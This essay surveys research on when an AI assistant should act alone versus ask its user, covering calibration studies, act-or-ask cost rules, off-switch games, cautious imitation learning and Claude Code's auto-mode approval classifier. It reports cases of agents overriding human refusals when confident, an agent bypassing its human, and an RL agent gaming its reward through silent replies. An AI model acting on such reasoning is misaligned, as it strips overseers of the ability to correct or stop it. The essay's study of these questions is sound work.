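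The firm answers aren't a perfect standard either, since people sometimes choose in haste. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants some of the cases in which GPT-4o had disagreed with them about allowing or denying access, along with its reasons. The participants sided with the model in 49% of these cases. They did so 60% of the time when they had originally allowed access, and 27% of the time when they had denied it. Some of them may have just found the explanation persuasive, but a good share of the "wrong" predictions were at least defensible.

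### When the agent makes mistakes

People also seem less willing to grant permissions when an agent makes mistakes, as Wu and colleagues conclude. In a quarter of their questions, the assistant mistakenly asked for data that the task didn't need. On ordinary requests, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% on the mistaken requests. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to about 79%.

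The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Each participant saw five requests with a mistake and fifteen without, so they had fewer chances to choose "always share" on the requests with a mistake, which could explain part of that change. It can't explain the increase in "never share", because participants also had fewer chances to choose that option. The study also compared reactions to different requests and did not follow anyone's trust over time, so people may have been reacting to the suspicious request more than to the agent.

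The effect, if real, is a problem for an assistant that relies on old answers. Ruth's approvals date from when the assistant was behaving well. After it sends her bank details to the wrong company, she may refuse things she used to allow, and its predictions will be too permissive when she is most worried about it.

### Is a model's confidence about one user calibrated?

Researchers commonly get a confidence level from a language model in two ways, with mixed results so far. They ask the model for a number, as Wu and colleagues did, or they look at the probability it assigns to each possible next word, such as "allow" or "deny".

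Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, tested whether word probabilities can measure a model's confidence. Small models predicted whether readers of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, based on between 3 and 71 of the reader's earlier reactions. About 61% of all reactions were likes. The larger model was right only 53.6% of the time, and it was almost as confident when wrong (72% on average) as when right (75%). A smaller version was less accurate, at 49.1%, but better calibrated, with an average gap of 16.5 points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 20 for the larger model.

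Training on other readers' reactions fixed most of this. The larger model's accuracy rose to 75.8%, and its calibration gap shrank to 0.6 points. But its confidence still averaged 66% on wrong predictions, compared with 78% on correct ones. Ruth's assistant could be this well calibrated and still have to ask her about most things, because it would rarely be confident enough to act.

Park and colleagues got good calibration without any such training, using a much stronger model. For 200 of the participants in their study of simulated survey answers, they asked Claude Opus 5.5 for the probability of each possible answer. They then calculated a *Brier skill score*, which compares the model with a forecaster who knows only how the whole sample answered each question:

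skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ that forecaster's Brier score)

A skill of 0 means the model does no better than the forecaster, and 1 means it is perfect. The simulations with only demographic facts scored 0.03, those with the interview scored 0.21, and those with both the interview and survey answers scored 0.28. All three were well calibrated. The demographic version had the smallest calibration error, but its probabilities contained almost no information about the individual, which makes it a real example of the base-rate predictor in the table. Adding the interview and survey answers made the probabilities more informative, but still far from certain.

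These were answers to an opinion survey, and calibration there may not carry over to other decisions. Calibration can also vary with how settled a preference is. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether assistants adjust their approach when a user's preference is established, uncertain or recently revised. The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, was 4.2 points for established preferences, 16.9 for uncertain ones and 25.3 for revised ones, so a test of only established preferences would have missed most of the difference.

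The phone study also shows the risk of choosing a model by its accuracy. Without any personal information, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority of users on 86% of the requests and GPT-4o on 80%. But GPT-4o's confidence tended to be higher when more people had made the same choice (a correlation of 0.51), while GPT-4.1's confidence averaged 97% and was unrelated to that agreement (−0.02). Both models are now old, but a developer who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 would have gained some accuracy and lost a signal the assistant could use to decide when to ask.

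Groschupp and colleagues also tried strict thresholds on the personalized version of GPT-4o. When it could allow a request only with 100% confidence but could deny one with 50%, it made no false grants and still decided 64.3% of the requests. However, about 30% of those decisions were wrong refusals. Without those thresholds, the model wrongly allowed about 10% of all requests and wrongly denied about 19%. Since users denied 56%, the model must have denied around 65% in total. That is close to the 64.3% it decided under the strict thresholds, which suggests that nearly all of those decisions were refusals. A system that grants almost nothing would get little done for Ruth.

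All of these figures also average over many people, and a predictor that is well calibrated across users could still be overconfident about Ruth. Only a large number of her own answers can show whether it is. If the assistant's confident decisions are wrong 10% of the time, it still has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right. With an error rate of 5%, the chance is 36%. So 20 correct decisions in a row would be only weak evidence that the error rate is 5% rather than 10%, and it could take Ruth years to make 20 decisions about sharing her passport.

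## When to act and when to ask

Wu and colleagues counted a prediction as confident when its stated confidence reached 0.91. Whether that is high enough for an assistant to act alone depends on how bad a wrong decision would be and how inconvenient asking would be. Estimates of those two quantities are enough to derive a confidence threshold for any action.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that Ruth would endorse an action, H the harm of taking it if she would not, and c the downside of asking her. Assume for now that she always answers correctly.

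If the assistant acts without asking, it does harm with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × H. If it asks, Ruth blocks every bad action and the only loss is c. She gets the benefit of a good action either way, so the benefit cancels out. Acting therefore beats asking only when

(1 − p) × H < c

Suppose a question costs Ruth 50 cents' worth of attention, and p is 0.95 for each of these actions:

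| Action | Harm if wrong | Expected loss from acting | Better choice | p needed to act unasked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder dishwasher tablets | $5 | $0.25 | Act | 0.90 |
| Buy a non-refundable train ticket | $100 | $5 | Ask | 0.995 |
| Permanently delete old financial records | $5,000 | $250 | Ask | 0.9999 |

The assistant is equally accurate in all three cases but should act alone in only one, so accuracy alone can't determine how much authority it should have. How accurate it must be to act alone depends on the action's stakes and on how easily Ruth could undo a mistake.

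The rule does support a version of the proposal. Rearranged, it lets the assistant act alone whenever H is below c / (1 − p), which is $10 at 95% accuracy, $50 at 99% and $500 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate doubles this limit. But p has to be the probability that the assistant is right about the action in question. Showing with 95% confidence that its error rate on deleting financial records is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 deletions without a mistake, which is more than Ruth will ever have to make.

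For high-stakes actions, it is usually more practical to lower H, the harm from a mistake. If deleted files stay in a trash folder for a month, a mistake that Ruth notices in time might cost her $5 instead of $5,000. But if she misses one mistake in ten, the average harm is about $500, and the assistant should still ask.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simpler policy: irreversible actions always need approval, and reversible ones generally don't. It counts purchases as irreversible, so Ruth would have to approve every box of dishwasher tablets. Reversibility is a reasonable stand-in for H when nobody has estimated the harm, but some irreversible mistakes do little harm. The guide also recommends more scrutiny for actions that are new to the agent, which makes sense because p is least reliable for those actions.

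The rule treats asking only as a way to prevent harm. Unless Ruth has given permission in advance, acting without asking may also have a downside when the agent guesses right, and the left side of the rule would then need another term.

### Horvitz's thresholds

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out this kind of reasoning for software assistants in the 1990s. His paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user about it, or do nothing.

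Horvitz assigned a utility, or value to the user, to each of these responses, both for when the user wanted the service and for when they didn't. The best response is the one with the highest average utility, weighted by the probabilities. Here is an example with invented utilities:

| Response | Ruth wants an appointment | Ruth doesn't want one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fill it in | 1 | 0.3 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
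| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If there is a 50% chance that Ruth wants an appointment, asking is worth 0.7 on average, filling it in 0.65 and doing nothing 0.6. Doing nothing is best below 40%, asking is best between 40% and 60%, and acting is best above 60%. The simple rule compares only acting and asking, so it lacks the lower threshold, below which an action is too unlikely to be wanted to justify a question.

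The thresholds depend on Ruth's circumstances. When she is absorbed in other work, an unwanted appointment window annoys her more. If the utility of an unwanted window drops from 0.3 to 0, the threshold for acting rises from 60% to 75%, although the assistant's predictions haven't changed. When she is in a rush, a failure to help is worse for her, which lowers the threshold for offering help.

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Maes and Kozierok's users had also set two thresholds. Horvitz added a way to calculate the thresholds from utilities, so that a user who disagreed with a threshold could see which utility to change.

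The more recent *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a fourth response, assisting, in which the agent offers a draft or suggestion that the user can reject. It counts interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and losses of privacy separately. A draft can be a good compromise when p is neither high nor low, because the agent does most of the work for Ruth but doesn't act on the draft until she accepts it.

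### What a question costs

Putting a price on a question is harder than the 50-cent figure implies, because the question interrupts the principal, takes time to answer, and may delay the agent while it waits. In studies of LookOut users, Horvitz found that they wanted more time with longer emails before the program offered to help, so the same question can be more or less disruptive depending on when it arrives.

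Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modeled a person who oversees several agents at once. Each agent lacks a piece of information, which it can look for in old records or request from the person, and it can work on other parts of its task in the meantime. Having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while the agent is busy. But each question can delay the answer to another agent's question, so the best order depends on everything that is waiting. In simulations, a policy that accounted for these delays had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. If Ruth has one agent for travel and another for her accounts, neither can work out by itself how much its question would delay an answer to the other.

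The harm from a mistake also depends on when it happens. In a task with many steps, later work builds on an early mistake and may have to be redone. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) used a decision model to choose where in a task the agent should stop for confirmation. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them, even though the agent asked more often.

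### Do models follow the rule?

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that if an agent's confidence is well calibrated, 1 − c/H is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost. They also show how overconfidence leads an agent to act when it should ask. For the train ticket, the threshold is 99.5%. If the assistant overstates its confidence by three points, it will buy tickets when the true probability that it is right is only 96.5%. It then takes on an expected loss of $3.50 to avoid a question that costs 50 cents.

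Researchers tested eight language models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. Each model predicted the decision with the help of a simple statistical rule, then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate the decision to a person. The prompt stated the rule's accuracy, and the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half its decisions. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano, and above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which would escalate most decisions even if the rule were perfect. Neither size nor model family explained the differences.

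No single threshold is right for every situation, and these prompts included no information about costs. But the results mean that a developer who swaps one model for another could drastically change how often an assistant asks before acting, without meaning to.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, so that it should act only if it was at least 75% likely to be right, and had it reason for longer, the share of its choices that followed this rule rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small model that they trained to write out the expected-cost calculation followed the rule almost perfectly, even on a kind of decision left out of its training. But when it wasn't given an accuracy figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. Stronger current models can surely do the arithmetic, but it is harder to know p, the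 chance of being right, for one person and one action.

### The off-switch game

The same structure appears in research on whether a machine would let a person turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The robot has three possible moves:

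- It can act immediately, bypassing the human, who receives U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

The robot's incentive to wait, written Δ (delta), is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[value of waiting] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average according to the robot's beliefs. Suppose acting looks better than switching off, and the human always decides correctly. Waiting then changes the outcome only when the action is bad, by preventing the harm. So Δ = (1 − p) × H, the left side of the act-or-ask rule, where H is the average harm of the action when it is bad. The game has no penalty for asking, so waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or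 bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she accepts, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Δ is the difference, 8, which also equals the 40% chance of a bad booking times its average harm of 20.

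If the assistant learns more about Alice and its range becomes −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Δ is only 0.5. Asking would no longer be worthwhile if the question itself made Alice worse off by more than half a point.

As the assistant becomes certain that the booking is good, Δ falls to zero, because there are no bad bookings left for Alice to catch. If asking has any drawback, however small, the assistant stops asking once it is certain enough. This is the proposal's logic, but Δ depends on what the agent believes, so an agent that is certain but wrong has just as little reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that overconfident agents will be hard to correct and underconfident ones ineffective. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so making it more uncertain than that for the sake of safety makes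 it less useful.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, examined what happens when the game's assumptions change. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless, so if giving feedback takes effort, the best robot sometimes acts without it. They point out that such a robot can still stop when someone tells it to. The original game treats skipping a question and disabling the off switch as one move, but for an assistant these are very different. Ruth might happily let her assistant order groceries without asking, but be alarmed if it ignored "stop".

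*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to tasks with many steps, where the agent repeatedly decides whether to "play" or "ask". The agent learns from rewards when to ask, so it may ask even when it has no doubt about what the person wants.

### Facts that only one side has

Ruth's answers would still be useful even if her assistant knew exactly what she values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly may still lack a fact the person knows, and so choose something the person knows to be disastrous. Ruth's assistant might know exactly how she feels about groceries, but not that she is going to her brother's for two weeks. A high p based on her preferences can therefore be wrong, and studying her preferences more closely wouldn't reveal why.

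The assistant may also know things Ruth doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

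| | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks whether to run the code, without saying whether it is old or new, the person should agree only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant can do better by sometimes acting without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and asking itself doesn't lower the payoff.

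But this result depends on the assistant asking a question that leaves out what it knows. If the assistant could say "this is the old version", the person could run exactly the code that works and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial fixes are less dependable. In some of their examples, giving the person more information or allowing limited communication led the best-performing assistant to defer less.

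### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose Ruth catches only a fraction r of the bad actions her assistant proposes. Asking then prevents (1 − p) × r × H of harm on average, and acting immediately is better when

(1 − p) × r × H < c

In the earlier train ticket example, with p = 0.95, H = $100 and c = $0.50, a question prevents $5 of expected harm if Ruth catches every mistake. If she catches half, it prevents $2.50 and is still worth asking. If she clicks "approve" almost automatically and catches one in twenty, it prevents only 25 cents, which is less than c, so the assistant is better off not asking.

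The assistant is no more trustworthy in the last case than in the first. It is still wrong one time in twenty, and each ticket it buys unasked carries an expected loss of $5. Ruth's carelessness makes asking her less useful, but it doesn't make buying without asking any safer. If the tickets aren't worth that risk, either the assistant shouldn't buy them or Ruth needs a better way to check them. A developer should measure r before concluding that approval is a waste of time, for instance by testing how often people catch dangerous commands. Ruth may be careless because of *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests. If so, every trivial question also lowers r for the important ones.

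Ruth may also refuse things she would have wanted. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to cover any pattern of mistakes. If B is the benefit of a good action and f the fraction of good actions she wrongly refuses, then adding a cost of asking to their result makes acting better when

(1 − p) × r × H < c + p × f × B

Wrongful refusals can matter a lot when p is high, because most proposals are good. In the second hotel example, p is 0.9, B is 45 and H is 5. Neth shows that even if asking is free, booking without asking is better once Alice's answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. At 2%, the assistant would do best to book the hotel even if she said no.

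Neth argues that the game was meant to protect people from agents with wrong beliefs about them. The assistant's choice would serve Alice better on average if its beliefs were right, but an agent that was badly mistaken about her could use the same calculation to dismiss her refusal as a slip. In his more worrying case, also adapted from Russell, a sufficiently confident agent carries out, without asking, a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange.

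Making Ruth's refusals binding solves only part of the problem, because an agent that expects her to refuse wrongly then has a reason not to ask. Ruth, or someone acting for her, would also have to decide which actions the agent must ask about, instead of leaving that to the agent's estimate of her reliability.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a particular kind of fallible human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. The probability that this person allows an action is

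1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone they are. They allow an action worth 3β about 95% of the time, and one worth −β about 27% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled)

Responsiveness is how much the probability of approval increases as the action gets better. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the person's answers track the action's value, and less when it is confident and the answers are close to random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where offering the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. However, the model probably overestimates how responsive tired adults are. Someone who approves requests without reading them could approve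 a disastrous action as easily as a harmless one.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach similar conclusions with an agent that learns what a person wants from a record of their choices, much as Ruth's assistant would. They also add a cost of communicating:

| | Agent is certain what the person wants | Agent is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
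| Person never errs, asking is free | Asking ties with the best alternative | Asking is best |
| Person sometimes errs, asking is free | Asking is never best | Depends on the uncertainty and the errors |
| Asking has a cost | Asking is never best, even if the person never errs | Depends on whether the answer is worth the cost |

In each of 1,000 simulations, an agent learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. Agents that kept only their best estimate of those preferences never asked. Agents that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes asked, even when they used a crude approximation.

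## An imitator that acts alone only when its models of the person agree

An agent can keep many rival models of a person, rather than a single best estimate, and act alone only as far as they agree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) works this idea out in full and is the most exact form of the proposal. Its imitator tests each decision separately rather than earning authority through an overall score, and it consults the person less often as its models converge.

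At each step in an endless series, either the imitator or the person chooses an action, and the world responds. Earlier theory assumed that a learner could start over after a failure. Here nothing resets, which is closer to Ruth's situation, since her assistant can't restart her relationship with a client it has offended.

### One decision, worked by hand

Each model of the person takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each action the person might choose next. Each model also has a weight, which measures how plausible it is, and the weights add up to 1. The imitator then works as follows:

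1. Whenever the person chooses, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the choice, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. Its own choices don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight. A model stays in consideration if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The designer picks α, a small number, in advance.
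3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities add up to 1 or less. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the person to choose.

Suppose Ruth receives an invitation, and her assistant has two models of her:

| | Weight | Accept | Decline | Propose another time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
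| Model B | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Lowest | | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If α is 0.1, model B stays, because its weight, 0.3, is more than 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.3). The lowest probabilities add up to 0.75, so the assistant asks Ruth with probability 0.25. If it asks and she proposes another time, A's weight becomes 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 and B's becomes 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09. After rescaling, the weights are 0.28 and 0.72, so this one surprising answer puts B ahead of A.

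With α at 0.4, the assistant would have dropped model B at the start, acted on model A alone, and never asked the person. A smaller α keeps more models that disagree, so the imitator is safer and asks more often.

This rule treats uncertainty differently from a confidence threshold. Suppose both models gave "accept" and "decline" a 50% chance each. An assistant that needed 90% confidence would ask Ruth every time, while the imitator would never ask, because its models agree completely, and would pick an answer at random. That makes sense if Ruth likes variety, but less sense if her answer depends on something only she knows, such as whether she will be at her brother's that week, because the models can't distinguish that reason from chance.

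### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's requests become rare. If you cube its probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the expected total is finite. The imitator may therefore never stop asking, but it can't keep asking at even a 1% rate.

They also prove that the correct model of the person probably never drops out. The chance that it ever does is at most α divided by that model's starting weight. As long as it stays, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the person would be, because it always uses the lowest estimate, so it never chooses by itself an action that Ruth would never take.

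Asking can make an action more likely than if Ruth had decided everything, because she may choose the same action when asked. If model A is correct, the total chance of proposing another time is 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.0625, compared with 0.05 if Ruth had decided everything. In general, the probability of an action on one step can rise by a factor of at most 1 plus the probability of asking. These factors multiply over many steps, but each shrinks toward 1 as requests become rarer.

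From this, Cohen and colleagues derive their main result. If an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the person acting the whole time, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. Nobody has to list the dangerous events beforehand or limit how bad they could be. The result assumes that the world responds the same way whoever chose the action, which would be false if a client resented automated replies.

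### A travel agency with fussy clients

To illustrate the algorithm, Cohen and colleagues simulated an employee who recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. For each recommendation, she says yes or no to four features: many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a good setting for Instagram photos. Each client wants each feature one-third of the time, two-thirds of the time, or always. That gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the employee.

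A client leaves if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. A client who always wants a restaurant with a Michelin star leaves after a single recommendation of a restaurant without one.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the employee an average of about 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client left. But on most steps no client needed anything, and all the models agreed on doing nothing. Clients needed about 12,300 recommendations per run, so the imitator consulted the employee on roughly one in 25 of them.

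The imitator was also very cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the model with nearly all the weight gave one combination of features a 22% chance for the second client. The imitator used 11%, because α was only 10⁻¹⁴ and models with almost no weight still counted.

This performance is far better than the theorems guarantee. If all the models start out equally likely, the theorem about requests bounds the sum of cubed probabilities at about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length, so this bound is uninformative. The bound on unlikely events is also uninformative for any event with a realistic chance of happening. The theorem about the correct model is much stronger, and puts the chance of ever dropping that model at about five in a billion.

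### Why accuracy alone gives no such guarantee

An ordinary predictor might be right 94.4% of the time, as the data-sharing predictor was on the quarter of decisions it was most confident about. If its errors are independent, it has about a 32% chance (0.944²⁰) of getting 20 decisions in a row right, and on average it gets 1.1 of the 20 wrong.

Treating mistakes as independent is optimistic for a long task, because each decision affects the next. Suppose the assistant wrongly accepts an invitation for Ruth to speak at a conference. The organizer then wants a title, a biography and her travel dates. Ruth would have declined, so her past choices may not show how she handles such requests, and the assistant has to guess. If every decision after the first mistake were also wrong, the average number of mistakes in 20 decisions would rise from 1.1 to about 8.5.

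Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a learner errs with probability ε in the situations the person's own choices lead to, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as about T²ε. This is because it can err at any of the T steps, and each error can lead to mistakes on up to T steps. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is about 4 mistakes, compared with the 0.2 expected if errors were independent. With a 5.6% error rate, the bound is more than 22 mistakes, which exceeds the number of steps, so it rules out nothing.

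Ruth's early records have this gap. While the assistant was asking her about nearly everything, it recorded only situations that her own decisions had produced. Once it acts alone, its own decisions produce new situations, and its measured accuracy doesn't cover them.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) offers a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the person says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those answers too. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the person could recover from the learner's errors. The paper demonstrates this on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where a crash does little harm and the learner can try again. Ruth's assistant could also collect her answers this way, but some of the mistakes it made during training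 would have real consequences.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that a learner can avoid quadratic growth and keep its losses proportional to T without this extra feedback. The learner has to train with a loss function that heavily penalizes giving a low probability to what the person did, and the person has to follow one consistent rule that the learner can represent. Accuracy alone still doesn't guarantee this, because the 2010 bound is the best available if all you know about a learner is its error rate. They also show that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the person's choices vary at random. Real people's answers do vary, as the retest figures for survey questions showed.

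Predictors can fail in another way when the agent also pursues a goal. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that maximize a reward while staying close to a prediction of what a trusted person would do. A careful predictor gives some probability to things the person would never do, because it can't rule them out in new situations. An agent searching for reward can find and exploit those possibilities.

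In the researchers' experiment, an agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. They limited how far it could depart from the predictions of a language model, Mixtral. The agent learned that when it said nothing, the student often said nothing back, which counted as neutral and earned a safe half score. Many of the agent's replies were silent even under the tighter limit, which roughly allows behavior Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations. In theory, using the lowest probability that any plausible model gives a behavior would close this loophole, since one model that rules out the behavior is enough to block it.

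### Shared blind spots and other limits

The guarantees assume that one of the imitator's models describes the person exactly. The models can be flexible enough to describe people whose habits change over time, but no computer model is likely to match Ruth perfectly. If every model is wrong about her in the same way, they agree, and the imitator makes the mistake without asking her. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think a good approximation of the person would probably be enough to keep bad events rare, but they haven't proved it.

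Choosing α is also difficult. It should be well below the starting weight of the correct model, but nobody knows that weight, and the paper gives no general advice for estimating it. In the worst case, the bound on requests grows with the fourth power of how implausible the correct model seemed at first. The paper suggests having the person make every decision at first, so that most of the wrong models lose their weight early. Ruth's first week with her assistant served much the same purpose.

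Considering every plausible model of a person is computationally infeasible in general, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe a practical approximation as an open problem. A handful of different models could replace the full set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the handful covers all the important possibilities.

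In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) try to avoid the heavy computation by having the agent ask when a situation is unlike any it has asked about before. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. But if the person's way of deciding also belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class, the agent can ask less and less often while the extra risk it adds falls toward zero.

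*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this from avoiding catastrophe to doing the job nearly as well as the person. The guarantee weakens quickly as it takes more numbers to describe a situation. With ten numbers, the agent's total shortfall over T steps can grow as T^0.95, which is almost as fast as T itself.

Even a perfect imitator would be only as safe as the person it imitates. If Ruth sometimes sends angry emails at midnight, her assistant will too. It also has no separate measure of harm, so if its models disagree equally about a newsletter and her tax records, it is as likely to ask her about one as the other. Matching her choices may also be the wrong aim, since some of them serve her badly. But restricting a system to humanlike behavior appeals to people who worry about much more capable systems. Cohen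 and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity's survival.

### Disagreement among language models

Nobody appears to have built the full imitator for a language-model agent, but several recent systems use parts of it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the closest one, an algorithm for combining several models when some may be unsafe. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and is more likely to accept it if the other models also give it a high probability. If it accepts nothing after a set number of tries, it abstains. With a single try and the strictest setting, it does the same calculation as in Ruth's invitation example, but abstains instead of asking.

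The chance of an unsafe output is at most the number of tries times the average risk of the safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. However, the method fails if all the models are unsafe. The algorithm could also abstain often, because even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text. This would be much less of a problem for an agent choosing among "accept", "decline" and "ask for another date" than for one writing a whole email.

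Some robots already treat disagreement as a reason for caution. *SIL* (2025) describes one that generates several interpretations of a spoken or written command and measures how much they differ before acting. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) compares an older method, in which the robot requests human control whenever its learned policies disagree, with one in which it first asks a simple clarifying question. The second method needed less human intervention because the robot requested physical help only when it had no suitable action. An assistant could likewise ask Ruth, "Is this trip for work?" before handing the whole booking back to her.

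Agents that operate computers usually escalate to a stronger model instead of a person. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) compare a small model's internal activity with its activity during past successes and failures, and hand over the task when the current activity looks more like the failures. On a test of computer tasks, their best combination succeeded 73.7% of the time, versus 72.9% for Claude Opus 5 working alone, at 19% lower cost. They avoided measuring disagreement between repeated samples because doing so at every step of a long task takes a lot of computation. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, similarly has an agent hand over when its estimated chance of success falls too low. Both methods predict whether the agent will complete the task, not whether Ruth would want it done, so an agent could be certain it can complete a purchase and still buy her the wrong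 kettle.

How reliable agreement is depends heavily on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models answered 85% of the problems on one mathematics test unanimously, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On a set of difficult science questions, only 77% of its unanimous answers were right, because the models shared errors. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports a worse result on medical exam questions, where the models' final level of agreement was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones (0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). How the agreement had formed was more informative, at 0.696. Wrong answers were also several times more likely than right ones to change when the models saw evidence against them.

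Those questions have correct answers, whereas Ruth's assistant has to predict a person, but models can share errors about people too. For example, the digital twins in Zhang and Ma's study nearly always accepted the hypothetical vaccine, whichever of five models they were built on. If Ruth would refuse it, an assistant that consulted all five would probably still accept on her behalf without asking her.

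## A deployed test: automatic approval in Claude Code

The full imitator remains theoretical, but many programmers already let software answer permission requests for them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs commands and contacts other services, and it used to stop and ask before most of these steps. In March 2026 Anthropic described *auto mode*, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans on August 14, after tests that Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). According to the product's documentation, *Permission modes*, it is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

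Auto mode is an *approval gate*, a separate component that allows or blocks each of the agent's proposed actions in the principal's place. It does not try to predict what the user would approve. In Anthropic's tests, it stopped a much larger number of dangerous actions than people did.

### What reaches the classifier

Most actions never get that far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineering report from March, describes three tiers:

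1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do specific commands that the user has approved in advance.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can usually review and undo them with version control, which keeps a history of every change.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including web requests, changes to files outside the project and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

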